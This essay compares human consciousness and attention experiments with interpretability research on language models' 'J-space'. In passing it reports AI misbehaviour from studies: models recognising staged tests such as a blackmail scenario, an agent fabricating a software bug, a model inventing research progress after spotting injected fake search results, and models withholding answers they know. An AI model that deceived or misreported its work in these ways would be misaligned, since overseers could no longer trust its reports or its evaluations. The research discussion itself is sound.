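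Some other architectures don't keep a record of every token. A state-space model compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size, which it updates with each new token. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (Morita, 2025) trained small models to read a list of 64 to 256 random numbers and then judge whether each of a series of test numbers had been on it. A transformer reached perfect accuracy so easily that the paper left it out of the main comparison. The state-space models made mistakes, but they were most accurate on the first items, and their accuracy on those items hardly fell during testing unless the list was too long. The number of items limits such a memory more than the time it has to hold them.

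A partial-report test might still suit models that have only a compressed state better than it suits transformers. These models can't reread the passage after the cue, so any detail they report must have survived in that state.

A person can also keep processing a display after it disappears, so the information may have changed form by the time a later cue comes. A transformer's encoding of the passage stays the same however long the cue is delayed.

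### Surprise

The same unexpected item can surprise a person only once, so Nartker and colleagues had to pool answers from many people. If a model keeps no memory of earlier conversations, a researcher can show it the same scene a thousand times, with and without the unexpected item, and measure that one model's hit rate and false-alarm rate.

A thousand runs of a model cannot replace a thousand observers, because in a deterministic model the internal states for a fixed prompt are identical on every run. The answers differ only because the software picks words at random. The runs show precisely how one model treats one scene, but the researcher needs many scenes and several models to draw a general conclusion.

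Starting a new conversation doesn't undo training, so a model trained on descriptions of the gorilla study may be primed to detect a gorilla in every conversation. Models can also recognise a staged situation as a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in most runs of the blackmail scenario. People in a psychology experiment also know they are in one, but they usually don't know what the experimenter is looking for. A researcher who wants to surprise a model therefore needs new material and should check whether the model recognises its purpose.

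### Capacity

Most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. The corresponding figure for J-space seems to be about 25, the typical number of J-lens vectors active at one position in a middle layer. Gurnee and colleagues got this number by describing a state with more and more J-lens vectors until another vector improved the description no more than a random direction would.

Many of the lens's 25 top-ranked words relate to the same idea. After the model had read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". To count separate ideas, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 unrelated words and applied the lens at each comma. About six of the words read so far ranked in the top 25 in at least one middle layer, but only one or two did in any single layer. When all the words came from one category, nearly the whole list appeared after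 the first few items, including words the model had not yet read.

The figure of six ideas for the model and the figure of three or four for humans measure different things. The human figure counts items people can report or compare after a delay. The six are words that pass a chosen cut-off in a ranking, and the model could presumably have named many more, because the whole list was still in its prompt. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, whose response appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), also question whether the number of active J-lens vectors shows how many concepts the model holds at once, since the lens misses concepts without a single-token name.

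Losing an item from J-space also matters less than losing one from human working memory, because the model can retrieve it from the cache. In lists that changed category every 20 words, the old category disappeared from the lens within a few words of the change. Within a category, words stayed in the lens long after the model had read them. The new topic cleared them, not the number of tokens that had passed.

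Dehaene and Naccache attribute inattentional blindness to the workspace's limited capacity, because an item that occupies it keeps another out. Sonnet 4.5 had trouble with multi-step arithmetic when it also had to keep another concept in mind, which suggests some competition in J-space. But this doesn't show that Shin's models left out the collapsed lung because the nodule had filled their J-space. The instruction to focus on the nodule is a simpler explanation. A researcher could test the capacity explanation on an open model by making the nodule task harder and checking whether the second finding disappears from the lens output.

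### All-or-none entry

Global workspace theory also predicts how information enters the workspace. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears, brain activity either dies away or suddenly becomes strong and widespread, which neuroscientists call ignition. If a stimulus is exactly at the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes causes ignition and sometimes doesn't.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar by making a word ambiguous. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries, A and B:

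mixture = (1 − α) × vector for B + α × vector for A

The experiment raised α from 0 to 1 for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In the early layers, the model's state moved smoothly from B to A as α rose. In layers from about 38% of the way through the model onward, it stayed near B and then switched abruptly to A. This measurement didn't use the Jacobian lens, so the lens can't have created the effect.

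The result shows that the model settles on one of two readings. In people, ignition also determines whether a weak stimulus reaches awareness at all, which this experiment didn't test. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, Erik Hoel raises the related objection that the "ignition" may just be the point at which the model commits to an interpretation, which an ambiguous prompt is bound to reveal. The most ambiguous mixtures led to different outcomes only in different sentences, because a deterministic model can't respond to the same input in two ways, as a person can, unless someone adds noise.

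Dehaene and Naccache propose a better test, in which a model is shown the same image at increasing contrast. The early layers should respond more and more strongly, while the object should be absent from J-space at first and then appear suddenly. They report no results from this test and do not yet regard ignition in J-space as fully demonstrated.

Whether a model's memory is all-or-none or graded would affect the statistics as well as the theory, because the correction for guessing in a partial-report test is valid only if memory is all-or-none. The abrupt switches sometimes seen in a model's states are not enough reason to assume that it is, since the logit margins on the logic task varied widely between conclusions that all received the same answer.

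### Who is the observer?

When a blindsight patient denies seeing a stimulus but then guesses correctly about it, the same person gives both answers. Probing studies compare the output of a classifier trained by researchers with the model's own answers, and the classifier and the model each have their own training and threshold. This is more like comparing a brain scan with what the person says. Giving the model itself a forced choice is closer to the human experiments.

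It is also unclear whether to attribute a model's answers to the network, which can continue any text in any voice, or to the assistant, a character that post-training teaches the network to produce. Gurnee and colleagues gave a base model and its post-trained version a message from a user who had taken Tylenol and was no longer in pain. While the post-trained model was still reading the message, the lens showed "safe" if the dose was 1,000 mg and "dangerous" if it was 8,000 mg. In the base model, it showed words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses. Yet the two models then gave similar answers. Post-training had apparently led the network to prepare the assistant's reaction earlier. A reading taken partway through a passage can therefore differ between two models whose reports agree.

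Butlin and colleagues also ask who the subject would be if a model were conscious. It might be each single pass through the network, or a whole conversation. Users tend to feel that they are talking to one lasting partner, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the "persistent interlocutor illusion". Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* argues that people can resist both this illusion and the conclusion that the model is conscious. The post adds that encouraging users to think of models as playing roles might help a little. Experiments on latent knowledge don't need to settle who the subject would be, but they do need to specify whether a result concerns the network's states, the assistant's answers or a probe's output.

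### What a report is after training

A person's report is useful evidence because what people perceive normally affects what they say. A model's statements about its own states may be partly learned phrases, because training also teaches it what to say about itself. Removing the strongest J-lens vectors made Sonnet 4.5 describe its own "stream of consciousness" in flat, mechanical language, but it also flattened the model's description of how a person felt on opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The vectors seem to support the language of experience in general.

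Training a model to report its states can also change those states. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during 10,000 tasks with questions about honesty and other principles, trained it only on thoughtful answers to those questions, and then tested it without asking them. In 27 cases where an agent had fabricated a software bug, the dishonesty score of the model's progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "honestly" now appeared in the lens before the model answered, and removing the vectors for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22. So if a developer trains a model to disclose more, the new disclosures may describe states that the training created, and they are poor evidence of what the model represented before.

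A missing report can also be deliberate. In a failure to report, the information doesn't reach the answer even though the model has no reason to hide it. A model can also refuse to give the information, or lie by using it to give an answer that it represents as false. Real cases can be hard to classify. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The lens showed "fake" and "injection", so the model had probably recognised the trick. Its answer left out the results, which may have been sensible, but it also described research progress that it had made up. Neither the omission nor the invention looks like a failure to notice.

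Sometimes nobody asked for the information a model leaves out. Gurnee and colleagues wrote the start of Sonnet 4.5's answer so that it chose an option the model had previously rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model went on to argue for the option in 88% of cases. When they began the answer with a factual error, or with a choice that clearly didn't suit the person described, the model argued for the wrong answer only 3% of the time. The model may have had an objection that it didn't state, but nobody had asked whether it agreed, so leaving the objection out was neither a refusal nor a lie.

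Researchers can separate some of these cases by removing the reason for hiding the information. Dingeto's models could answer correctly when they weren't instructed to answer wrongly, so they had the information and were withholding it. Researchers can also remove the information itself. A model needs information about the right answer to avoid it reliably, so removing that information should make its lies less consistent. If the information never reached the answer, removing it should not affect the model's answers. A score below chance is not enough to identify a lie, because some models that judged authorship scored below chance but had no reason to deceive.

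### Similar behaviour and different mechanisms

A model can give the same result as a person on a psychological test for different reasons. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that an experimental manipulation can change a model's behaviour as expected without engaging the intended process. Its example is a test of emotional awareness, in which a model can write suitable descriptions of emotions without having the capacity that the test measures in people. Similarly, a model counting ribs may not mention a star because it is following an instruction about what to write, while a person counting passes may not mention a gorilla because their attention is limited. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore sets its highest standard of evidence for claims that people and models share a mechanism, requiring both a close match in behaviour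 and a detailed study of the model's internals.

The work on J-space does study the internals, but Hoel argues that its method favours the conclusion. The researchers defined J-space by its effect on what a model says, so its contents are unsurprisingly reportable and influence later layers. Hoel goes too far when he thinks that reasoning and flexible use also follow naturally from reportability. The definition of the lens didn't guarantee that swapping J-lens vectors would change the answers to two-step questions, or that removing them would leave some simpler tasks almost intact. Butlin and colleagues also say that these effects were not predictable.

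Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless think that the evidence falls short of a workspace in the full sense. They find strong support for a privileged set of representations that the model can report and reason with, but they are less sure that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and where it goes. The traditional theory also requires specialised modules that all receive the same contents, and the researchers don't claim to have found such modules.

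The structure may also vary between models. Sonnet 4.5 divides fairly sharply into early, middle and late layers, but Gurnee and colleagues note that the transitions are more gradual in some models. Hoel cites someone else's early analysis, which found no sharp division in a range of open models. That analysis wasn't an exact replication, so it doesn't yet refute the finding, but it is a reason to test more models before generalising.

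### What the gap says about experience

If a probe finds a fact in a language model whose output denies knowledge of it, that doesn't show that the model experienced something it couldn't report, the way Block believes Sperling's observers did. Block starts with observers who everyone agrees are conscious, and asks how much they experience. There is no such starting point for a language model. A spam filter may calculate a precise score and display only the word "spam", and nobody takes this as a sign that it experiences the score.

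The main theories don't support the inference either. According to global workspace theory, information outside the workspace is unconscious, so if J-space is a workspace, latent knowledge that never enters it is the part of the model least likely to be experienced. Theories that allow experience without access tend to add other requirements. Recurrent processing theory, for example, requires feedback from later stages to earlier ones, which a standard transformer lacks within a single pass. Butlin and colleagues also cite Block in connection with the view that consciousness may need living cells.

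Gurnee and colleagues compare the model that breaks lines correctly without a count in its J-space to a person with blindsight. In both, information guides behaviour but isn't in a form that can be reported. However, the model could state the line's length when asked, whereas asking blindsight patients what they see doesn't give them ordinary sight.

None of this rules out experience in models. Dehaene and Naccache expect the supposed mystery of experience to disappear once scientists fully understand how conscious information is processed, and they think Claude has many of the ingredients. Butlin and colleagues think the J-space results should modestly raise the estimated chance that language models are conscious, but they remain highly uncertain. Researchers developed theories of consciousness mainly by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people, so they may leave out conditions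 that all people meet, such as having a living body. Both commentaries base their case on information that the model can access and use, so a failure to report does not strengthen it.

### What works without the analogy

Most of the method doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. A random cue after a passage measures how much information a model can use when prompted, and trials without the item give a false-alarm rate. A forced choice shows whether a model that outputs "no" can distinguish the options. Interventions test whether an answer depends on a particular representation. Neel Nanda, who replicated some of the J-space results, takes no strong view on whether J-space resembles a global workspace, and considers the resemblance the least interesting of the paper's claims.

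The measurements need different labels. Researchers should replace "cue delay" with the number of tokens between the passage and the cue, and report it with the number of similar items in between and the model's type of memory. They should report a capacity figure with the task and cut-off that produced it. If a model leaves out an item under a narrow instruction, they should call this an omission, and use "blindness" only when the model also fails a direct question about the item.
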